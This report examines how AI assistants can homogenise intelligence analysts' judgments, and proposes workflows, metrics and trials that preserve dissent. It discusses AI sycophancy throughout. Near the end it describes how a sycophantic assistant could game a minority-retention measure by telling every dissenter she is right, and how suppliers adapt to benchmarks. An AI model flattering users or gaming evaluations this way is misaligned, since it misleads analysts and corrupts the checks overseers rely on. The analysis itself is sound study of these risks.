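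Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the training reward into five parts, so that resisting pressure and following supplied evidence earn separate credit. This reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test using kinds of pressure absent from training. Suppliers may also have to act before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked three open models through training and found that sycophancy was typically well established before that stage began. This weakens the suspicion that preference training is the main cause, and an agency that buys a finished model can't easily undo sycophancy learned that early.

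### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic writes that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to favour approaches that help people weigh evidence for themselves, and to avoid contributing to "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

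Anthropic allows Claude to share its views and say when a claim is false, and counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when Claude has good reason to. Claude can write arguments that differ from its considered view when a user requests them, such as counterarguments to her own draft, and these don't count as lies.

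According to *Claude's new constitution*, a forum copy of Anthropic's announcement, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, partly by having Claude generate training examples from it. But stating an aim doesn't show that the training achieves it. Even a model that followed the passage perfectly would give five analysts the same probability of attack, because honesty requires a consistent answer. The passage could still lead the model to present the evidence and other explanations with its answer, so that each analyst can weigh them.

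### Asking for several answers, and assigning personas

Prompting takes fewer resources than training, and an analyst can do it herself. In *verbalized sampling*, she asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a program can then pick one answer at random according to those probabilities. An analyst can skip that step and read the full list, since picking one answer would hide the others.

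The probabilities in verbalized sampling may add little variety to the answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on simple questions with many valid answers. When the model could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all valid answers produced 93 per cent of them, compared with 78 per cent for the original verbalized sampling prompt. Probabilities would still help an analyst see which alternatives the model rates as serious.

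One version of the prompt, printed in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), ends by telling the model to "Randomly sample the responses from the full distribution". Models are bad at this, according to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). An assistant might therefore put the chance of a bluff at 30 per cent and still answer "attack" in each of ten separate chats. *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that training can mostly close this gap between stated probabilities and answers, reducing the error on two tasks from 0.25 to 0.04 or less. Until suppliers train models this way, colleagues who each ask for a single answer will see less doubt than the model can express.

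A *persona* is a description of someone whose viewpoint the model should take. Yao's July 2026 audit compared five levels of persona detail, three conversation formats and four low-effort tricks. One sentence naming an occupation widened the range of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best trick did. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives barely helped. Adding age, race, gender and location to the occupation did not consistently widen the range further, and it narrowed the range on some models.

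Questioning each persona separately over several rounds produced largely different opinions from having personas talk to one another, so using both methods produced a wider range than either did alone. But personas that could see one another's answers converged. Compared with using no personas, the most detailed personas raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46 per cent when each answered alone, but by only 15 per cent in group discussion.

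For Country X, this suggests asking the model separately for the views of a logistics officer, a central banker and a diplomat, then combining the answers. Each might notice something different, such as ammunition, bank reserves or the deadline. But one model would still be playing all three roles, and Yao concedes that the measures could reward irrelevant or implausible opinions.

### Suppliers, evidence and personal models

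An agency with two suppliers could give each model to half its analysts instead of switching everyone from one to the other. Since different companies' models share many errors, the second model adds only about half as much as an independent opinion would, and less if it is clearly weaker. Disagreement between the two groups may also come from differences between the products, so someone has to find out what evidence or assumption the groups disagree about.

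Giving the models different evidence may work better. In the simulated markets described earlier, extra AI traders stopped helping when they all relied on the same information. *DIVERGE* (2026) examines how a search-based assistant can vary what it retrieves, for example by rewriting the query several ways or by ranking documents partly by how much they differ. Just prompting such an assistant for diversity worked poorly.

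However, splitting the evidence creates a hidden profile, in which no team has all the facts it needs, and groups are bad at solving those. If only one team's assistant sees the bank withdrawals, the teams must later exchange facts deliberately. An adversary can also plant one story in many places, so separate teams may still see it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton student's thesis on language models in intelligence analysis, describes a Twitter monitoring system whose weaknesses included hostile content.

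Another option is to let each analyst's assistant adapt to her. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, compared shared and personal models mathematically. Each writer has a preferred style and conforms to the model by a fraction λ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A personal model learns partly from its own user, by a fraction ρ, and partly from everyone. In the long run, the distance between two writers' styles is:

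- with a shared model, **(1 − λ) × their original distance**
- with personal models, **(1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) × their original distance**

If λ is one half, a shared model halves the distance. Retraining the model on the writers' own output changes the common style, but the distance stays halved. If ρ is two thirds, personal models preserve three quarters of the distance, and if ρ is 1 they preserve all of it. In a simulation of 100 writers, the study's measure of variety was three times as high with full personalisation as with none.

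The paper also shows why writers might conform too much. A distinctive style benefits both its owner and other writers, who stand out against it. Suppose conforming is worth 3 to each writer, distinctiveness 1, and staying true to her own style 1. Each would choose a λ of two thirds, but they would all be better off if they all chose one half. Their writing would then have less than half the variety that would be best for them, by the paper's measure, which squares distances.

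Thejaswi and colleagues limit personalization to style and exclude opinions. An assistant fully personalized to each analyst's opinions would be sycophantic, and would preserve disagreement by never giving analysts a reason to change their minds.

### First judgments, separate teams, stored dissents and labels

Recording each analyst's judgment before she opens the assistant probably gives the most benefit for the effort of all these methods. She enters her explanations, a probability and her main reason before the system unlocks the chat. The agency can then see what the assistant changed and choose how much weight to give its answer, rather than leaving that to each analyst's habits. The method fails if analysts enter arbitrary answers to get past the form, or have already asked the assistant on another screen.

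A separate team that works without the assistant keeps its framing of the question and its choice of sources independent, as well as its numerical estimates. The earlier example of twenty analysts, in which those who consult the assistant move halfway to its answer, gives a rough idea of the effect on accuracy.

| Error variance of the group's average | Good assistant (error variance 0.5) | Mediocre assistant (error variance 0.9) |
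|---|---|---|
| Nobody consults it | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Everybody does | 0.185 | 0.285 |
| Ten do and ten don't | 0.169 | 0.194 |
| First judgments averaged, assistant given its best weight | 0.162 | 0.189 |

Splitting the group works better than having everyone consult either assistant, and it removes most of the risk of using the mediocre one. The method in the last row does slightly better still, but it requires records good enough to work out the best weight. These figures assume that the assistant's errors are unrelated to the analysts', which is optimistic. Splitting the group fails if the unaided team reads the other team's drafts, or if managers staff the unaided team with people they can spare.

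Storing dissents word for word guards against a problem that Abdulhai and colleagues found, in which an AI correcting grammar changed the writer's conclusion. The dissenting analyst writes in a field that the assistant can't edit, and ordinary software copies the text into every later summary and checks that each character matches. This keeps the text intact but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. A summary of a summary may also have no room for the dissent, so the agency needs a rule that any document containing a key judgment must also contain the dissent from it.

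Pfaff proposes marking what AI contributed, and the label could also identify the particular answer. If the labels on five cells in five tables list the same model version and the same retrieved reports, a reader can count those cells as roughly one opinion. Software can label text that analysts paste in, but not an idea that an analyst picked up from the model and wrote up days later, so a missing label would not prove independence.

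### One estimate through a combined workflow

Suppose six analysts must estimate the chance that X will attack. Three will use an assistant and three won't.

| Step | What happens | What the system logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | A manager words it two ways, "Will X attack?" and "What is X doing?" | Both wordings and their author |
| 2. First judgments | Each analyst privately lists explanations, a probability and a reason | The entries, with times |
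| 3. Team work | The teams work apart, and the assistant lists evidence and explanations before probabilities | Model version, prompts, reports retrieved, full answers |
| 4. Second judgments | Each analyst updates her probability privately | The new figure and what changed it |
| 5. Joint meeting | The teams exchange facts, then compare tables, then numbers | Disputed cells, their source labels, and facts new to either team |
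| 6. Final judgments | Each analyst gives a last figure, and anyone who disagrees with the draft writes a dissent | The figures, and the dissent word for word |
| 7. Editing | The assistant polishes everything except the dissent | Every edit, and a check that the dissent is unchanged |

The assistant puts the chance of attack at 80 per cent, and its three users move halfway towards that.

| Probability of attack | First | Second | Final |
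|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts 1, 2 and 3 (with the assistant) | 70, 50, 30 | 75, 65, 55 | 70, 60, 40 |
| Analysts 4, 5 and 6 (without it) | 60, 45, 30 | 60, 45, 30 | 55, 45, 30 |
| Average | 47.5 | 55 | 50 |

At step 2, analyst 5 lists the seizure of a single border district. The assistant's list omits it, but it becomes a column in the joint table because she recorded it first. At step 4, analyst 3 says she raised her estimate from 30 to 55 because the assistant claimed that a bluffer would not send blood to field hospitals. Analysts 1 and 2 have marked the same cell the same way, and at the meeting the labels show that all three marks came from that claim. The other team has marked the cell differently. Analyst 4 remembers that X sent blood to the same hospitals two years ago, before a show of force that ended in talks, and analyst 3 lowers her estimate to 40.

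The finished text puts the chance of attack at 50 per cent. Analyst 6, from the State Department, dissents, putting it at 30 per cent, and the text quotes her verbatim: "A government that wanted us to see blood deliveries would arrange them exactly like this." The next month's AI-written summary includes the same quotation.

If all six had consulted the assistant at the start and moved halfway to its estimate, their average would have been 64 per cent and nobody would have been below 55. The example doesn't show that 50 is more accurate than 64. But because the disagreement was preserved, the president learns that the case for expecting an attack relies on one disputed reading of the blood deliveries, and she can order a closer look at the hospitals.

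### What the methods cost

If the first judgment takes each analyst half an hour, the two later ones a quarter of an hour each and the meeting two hours, the workflow takes 18 working hours in total. An agency can spend that much time on an estimate that takes three weeks, but not on an item due by morning. For the shorter item, it could ask analysts for only the first judgment, given as a number and one sentence. The computing cost is harder to predict. Xu and colleagues cite a small audit in which none of eight papers on AI agents reported what their systems cost to run.

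Analysts who work without the assistant are also less accurate when its advice is good, and an official who reads a single paper by one of them doesn't get the benefit of a group's average. It makes sense to keep separate teams for questions where several people's judgments will be combined, and to let analysts use the assistant freely for routine papers.

Any method that asks for alternatives can produce artificial ones. If a draft gives equal space to an attack judged 60 per cent likely and a theory judged 2 per cent likely, a hurried reader may remember them as equally likely. It helps to print the probability beside each alternative, tie each objection to the specific report or assumption in dispute, and move AI-generated objections that no analyst adopts to an annex. Moving an objection to the annex is risky because it may be right even if it is unpopular, so the log should keep it.

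Variety can also be purely verbal. The Llama model that suggested Bellroy twice gave different reasons each time, which Li and colleagues count as a meaningful difference. A shopper might agree, but both answers would send her to the same shop. An analyst can check an AI's alternatives by giving each one a column in the evidence table. If "coercive signalling" and "a bluff to win concessions" get the same mark in every row, they are the same alternative.

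## How to test whether an assistant preserves useful disagreement

Developers usually test a model by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. That score doesn't show whether the model makes the same mistakes as the analysts. Suppose an agency tests an assistant on 100 old yes-or-no questions and it gets 80 right. The majority answer among the agency's analysts, working without the assistant, was also right on 80. If the assistant missed the same 20 questions, it would have confirmed all of the analysts' mistakes. If it missed a different 20, its disagreement would have pointed to all 20 of their mistakes, along with 20 questions they had answered correctly.

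The score also leaves out how many analysts consult the assistant, how far they move towards its answer, and what they would have concluded without it. An agency needs all of this information to work out the effect on a group, and can get it only by testing people. Some existing tests measure more than the number of right answers, and parts of them are worth borrowing, but they score a text or a model's behaviour rather than what a group of analysts believes before and after using an assistant.

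### Counting different texts and viewpoints

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced a measure of how many different items a collection effectively contains. Software rates the similarity of every pair of items from 0 to 1, puts the ratings in a square table and divides them by the number of items. It then calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ, which are numbers that add up to 1. The score is

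**exp(−Σ λ log λ)**

If the items within each group are identical and items in different groups have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the total. Suppose six of ten analysts explain X's troop movements as an attack, three as a bluff and one as an exercise. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 2.5. If, after the analysts consult an assistant, nine say attack and one says bluff, the score falls to 1.4.

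The Vendi score doesn't measure the quality of explanations. The first score would still be 2.5 if the tenth analyst had blamed astrology instead of an exercise, and Friedman and Dieng advise using a separate measure of quality alongside the Vendi score. The score also differs from the effective number of analysts, which depends on errors, because ten analysts can write ten quite different explanations and all give the same wrong probability.

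Real texts are usually partly alike, so the score depends on how software judges similarity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. A perfect ranking scores 1. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 and the best measure 0.88, but the most popular one, the average distance between pairs, did much worse. Yao relied mainly on that average in the audit of personas, which is a reason to treat the audit's exact figures with caution, though Yao also counted clusters of opinions.

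Benchmarks of viewpoint coverage compare an answer with the opinions people hold. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions about values and politics. Participants wrote their views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their views. Software sorted participants into camps based on the votes. A model counted as covering a camp's view if the camp's members rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

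On average, each model covered 35 to 41 per cent of the views on a question, and all eight together covered only 69 per cent. Models that other people had judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views, perhaps because a bland answer can leave out both sides. This comparison included only seven models, but an agency should be wary of choosing the assistant that sounds most balanced.

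A model can raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that also appear on the human list. If the human list contains four explanations of X's movements and an assistant offers ten, including all four, its coverage is 100 per cent and its validity is 40 per cent.

The human list is limited because an explanation that nobody on the panel thought of doesn't count. A perfect score also doesn't rule out complete convergence, since five analysts can read the same fair list and all settle on the same probability.

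### Testing how a model behaves towards others

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) combined a test of sycophancy with a measure of viewpoint coverage. They broke people's replies to open questions into separate claims and counted how many of those claims a model's answer included. Coverage fell when the user revealed her beliefs. An agency could easily copy this by asking its assistant about Country X twice, once with the agency's current line in the question and once without, and comparing the explanations listed in the two answers.

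Passing a sycophancy test doesn't protect disagreement, though, since a model that never bends to its users can still draw their views together.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 240 team tasks. In each task, one teammate follows a script that causes a problem, such as having the decisive fact but not realising that it matters. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 per cent of the tests of sharing and seeking information, while openly available models passed 30 per cent. But the leading models fully passed only 14 per cent of the conflict tests, and in 81 per cent of runs they accepted a teammate's weaker offer. Those conflicts were negotiations rather than disputes about evidence, so the results are only weak evidence that an AI dissenter might give in too easily.

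Wu and colleagues scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when it had all the facts, so that a team failure reflected poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. A trial with analysts needs a similar comparison between solo and team performance. But all the teammates in these tests were scripts or other models, so the results don't show what people come to believe.

### Grading papers against Directive 203

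Reviewers already grade a sample of each agency's finished reports on a four-point scale for each of the analytic tradecraft standards in Directive 203, one of which requires analysis of alternatives (National Intelligence University, 2024). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted the standards to AI systems. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) proposed judging an AI tool by whether it offers plausible alternatives, states their assumptions, and explains why each is less persuasive than the main judgment.

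Models may already be good at analysis of alternatives, the standard closest to dissent. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) summarises a study in which John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the official scale. The models got some of their highest ratings on that standard, but struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. An assistant can therefore rate highly for analysis of alternatives without preserving anyone's actual disagreement.

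Reviewers also grade one paper at a time, so five analysts could all get full marks for papers with the same AI-written paragraph on bluffing. ODNI's directive tells analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to customers' attention, but a reviewer can't mark a paper down for omitting a disagreement that never arose. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks researchers how to verify that a model complies with the directive. The unit lists objectivity, political independence and traceable sources, but not alternatives.

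The grades may be unreliable. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) found that individual raters applied the standards inconsistently even after training, while pooled ratings had good to excellent reliability. They recommend at least three raters for each product. van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, noted that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public, which makes the scale harder for outsiders to test. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* points out that the directive is based on the assumption that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. An agency can check this assumption only by comparing grades with outcomes.

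### A trial on past questions

A trial could use old questions whose outcomes the agency knows, such as whether a government would hold an election on time or a ceasefire would last a month. For each question, organisers would assemble the reports that were available when it was still open. The trial would then run as follows:

1. Each analyst reads the file alone and records a probability, the explanations she considered and her main reason.
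2. A computer randomly assigns her to reread the file without AI, to consult a standard assistant, or to consult one designed to preserve dissent, for example by showing evidence before conclusions.
3. After the same amount of time in every group, she answers again.
4. Researchers compare both sets of answers with the outcomes.

Analysts answer before they are assigned to a group, so the assistant can't affect who counts as the minority. The test also needs the group that rereads the file, because people change their minds when they look at evidence again, and those with unusual first answers tend to move closer to everyone else.

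| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Brier score | Score each analyst's probabilities, then average the scores | Whether a reader of one analyst's paper is better off |
| Pooled Brier score | Average the probabilities of random panels of five, then score the averages | Whether a reader of a joint estimate is better off |
| Error correlation | Compare pairs of analysts' errors across all the questions | Whether analysts now make the same mistakes |
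| Hypotheses considered | Count the distinct explanations on each panel's lists, and how many of them reviewers find plausible | Whether alternatives have disappeared |
| Minority retention | Divide the number who still hold a minority view by the number who held it at first | Whether dissenters gave up their views |

Measuring everyone's errors against the same outcomes can inflate the correlation between those errors, as it probably did in Spiro's study of Metaculus. The difference in correlation between groups that answered the same questions therefore matters more than the level of correlation in any one group.

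Yao's method of extracting opinions can be used to count hypotheses, using software to group those that mean the same thing. People checked 398 of the extracted opinions and judged 98 per cent faithful to the text. Yao also split answers produced in the same way into two random halves, and found that about 30 per cent of the kinds of opinion in one half were missing from the other. An agency should expect a similar effect, so if a third of the unaided group's explanations are missing from the assisted group's lists, most of that gap could be chance.

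### Minority retention: an invented example

*Minority retention* is the share of people holding a minority view before consulting an assistant who still hold it afterwards. In an invented example, each group has 100 analysts, of whom 70 at first expect X to attack and 30 think it is bluffing. After using the standard assistant, 12 of the 30 still think X is bluffing, so minority retention is 40 per cent. Among those who only reread the evidence, 27 of the 30 still do, or 90 per cent. Of the 18 who changed their minds after using the assistant, about three would probably have done so anyway, so the assistant accounts for about 15.

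Losing those 15 dissenters is harmful if X was bluffing, but if X attacked, the assistant helped 15 people correct a mistake. Researchers therefore need many questions, and must calculate retention separately for minorities that turned out to be right and those that turned out to be wrong. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 minority judgments across the whole trial, of which 200 are right.

| Group | Right minority views kept | Wrong minority views kept | All minority views kept |
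|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 of 200 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 90% |
| Standard assistant | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40% |
| Dissent-preserving assistant | 160 of 200 (80%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40% |

Overall retention is the same for both assistants, but analysts using the standard one abandoned 120 correct dissents, compared with 40 for those using the dissent-preserving one. The dissent-preserving assistant also led more analysts to drop wrong views. Its retention rate is 50 points higher for correct dissents than for wrong ones, while in the other groups the two rates are equal.

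An assistant can't know which dissenters are right, but it can help them check their reasons. Suppose one analyst thinks X is bluffing because she remembers that X once shipped blood and then took no action. The assistant finds the report of that shipment, which gives her view better support. Another analyst thinks X is bluffing because he has mistaken last year's photograph of empty depots for this week's. The assistant points out the date, and he changes his mind. An assistant that protected every dissent would have left him with his mistake. Checking reasons this way works only when the evidence favours the truth. If X staged the evidence, good help could lead analysts to abandon the right view.

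But a wide gap alone doesn't show that an assistant preserves disagreement. Suppose an assistant is right on 70 per cent of questions, whether or not the minority is right, and every analyst adopts its answer. The minority then keeps 70 per cent of its right views and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. The gap is 40 points, even though all the analysts now agree. The error correlation would reveal this, because they would all make the same mistakes.

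Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a minority view. When there are several possible explanations, it is convenient to group analysts by the one they consider most likely. If analysts are estimating a single probability, researchers might count anyone at least 20 percentage points from the median as in the minority.

### What could spoil the trial

The agency may not have enough resolved questions to detect a difference between two groups. If the difference between their pooled Brier scores typically varies by 0.10 from one question to the next, researchers need about 200 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02, and nearly 800 for a difference of 0.01. If the minority is right on a fifth of 200 questions, researchers can observe what happens to correct dissent on only 40. Recruiting more analysts helps much less than adding questions.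 The experiment with 300 executives, for example, used only one share price.

Old outcomes may also be in the model's training data. Douven compared models' accuracy on prediction-market questions settled before and after each model's training data ended. All 11 models with questions in both periods did better on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. On 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended, Claude Opus ranked ninth of 15 models, down from second on the original set.

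The trial could favour the wrong assistant if the outcome of a case is available to both, through training data or web search. The assistant that changes analysts' judgements more, probably the standard one, will then look better. Organisers can reduce this risk by using recent questions and turning off web search. Analysts remember outcomes too, so organisers should give them cases from other desks and exclude anyone who recognises a case.

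Secret reports are less likely to have leaked, and they resemble the material analysts use. But only cleared staff can take part in a classified trial, and outsiders can't check the results. An agency could run the same design on public documents with outside volunteers, publish that version, and see whether its classified results agree.

Rare disasters need a different test, because an event with a 1 per cent chance will happen only about twice in 200 questions. Organisers could write fictional cases, put a vital warning sign in one analyst's file, and count how often it reaches the panel's final draft. This would test whether a warning survives the process, but not how often real warnings are right.

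A model update halfway through a trial can also spoil it, because the results then mix two versions. The agency's contract should keep the version fixed during the trial, and the agency should record the version with every answer. A year-long trial may still end up assessing a model that nobody uses any more, so shorter trials, repeated with each major version, would be more useful.

Finally, suppliers will adapt to any measure that wins contracts. A sycophantic assistant could achieve nearly perfect minority retention by telling every dissenter that she is right, though its retention rates for right and wrong minorities would then be almost the same. Suppliers could also adapt to viewpoint benchmarks. Fu and colleagues trained models to cover more views, then evaluated them on Poole-Dayan's 60 questions, but changed the AI judge's instructions so that it looked for at least one clear perspective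 matching the user's. This suits an answer written for several people, but it also favors a long list of views. Fu and colleagues openly describe this as an adjusted setting. An agency could keep some of its questions secret from suppliers, as Wu and colleagues did with 80 of their 240 tasks.

### Monitoring after deployment

A habit of deferring to an assistant could take months to form, so a trial that lasts a few weeks might miss it. The audit logs that Pfaff recommends in the CIA's journal would help reviewers identify how the assistant contributed to a wrong estimate. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of correct estimates, to avoid the bias of investigating only failures.

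An agency can also keep a small, permanent comparison group. On a random tenth of questions, it could lock the system until every analyst has entered a first judgment, and on a few of those it could keep the system locked throughout. Directive 203 already requires each agency to evaluate its own products. Reviewers could read several analysts' papers on the same question together and look for shared reasons and missing explanations that they would not notice in any single paper.

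Model updates complicate a trial, but they are useful here. If analysts' probabilities move closer together in the week a new version arrives, on subjects where little else has changed, the new version is a likely cause. Outages allow the reverse comparison, which is whether probabilities spread apart when analysts lose access to the assistant.

A fall in the number of formal dissents is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have persuaded people, the evidence may have improved, or analysts may have become afraid to object. Comparing analysts' private first judgments with the final text would help distinguish these causes, but only if analysts record what they really think. They are more likely to do so if managers see only team-level figures.
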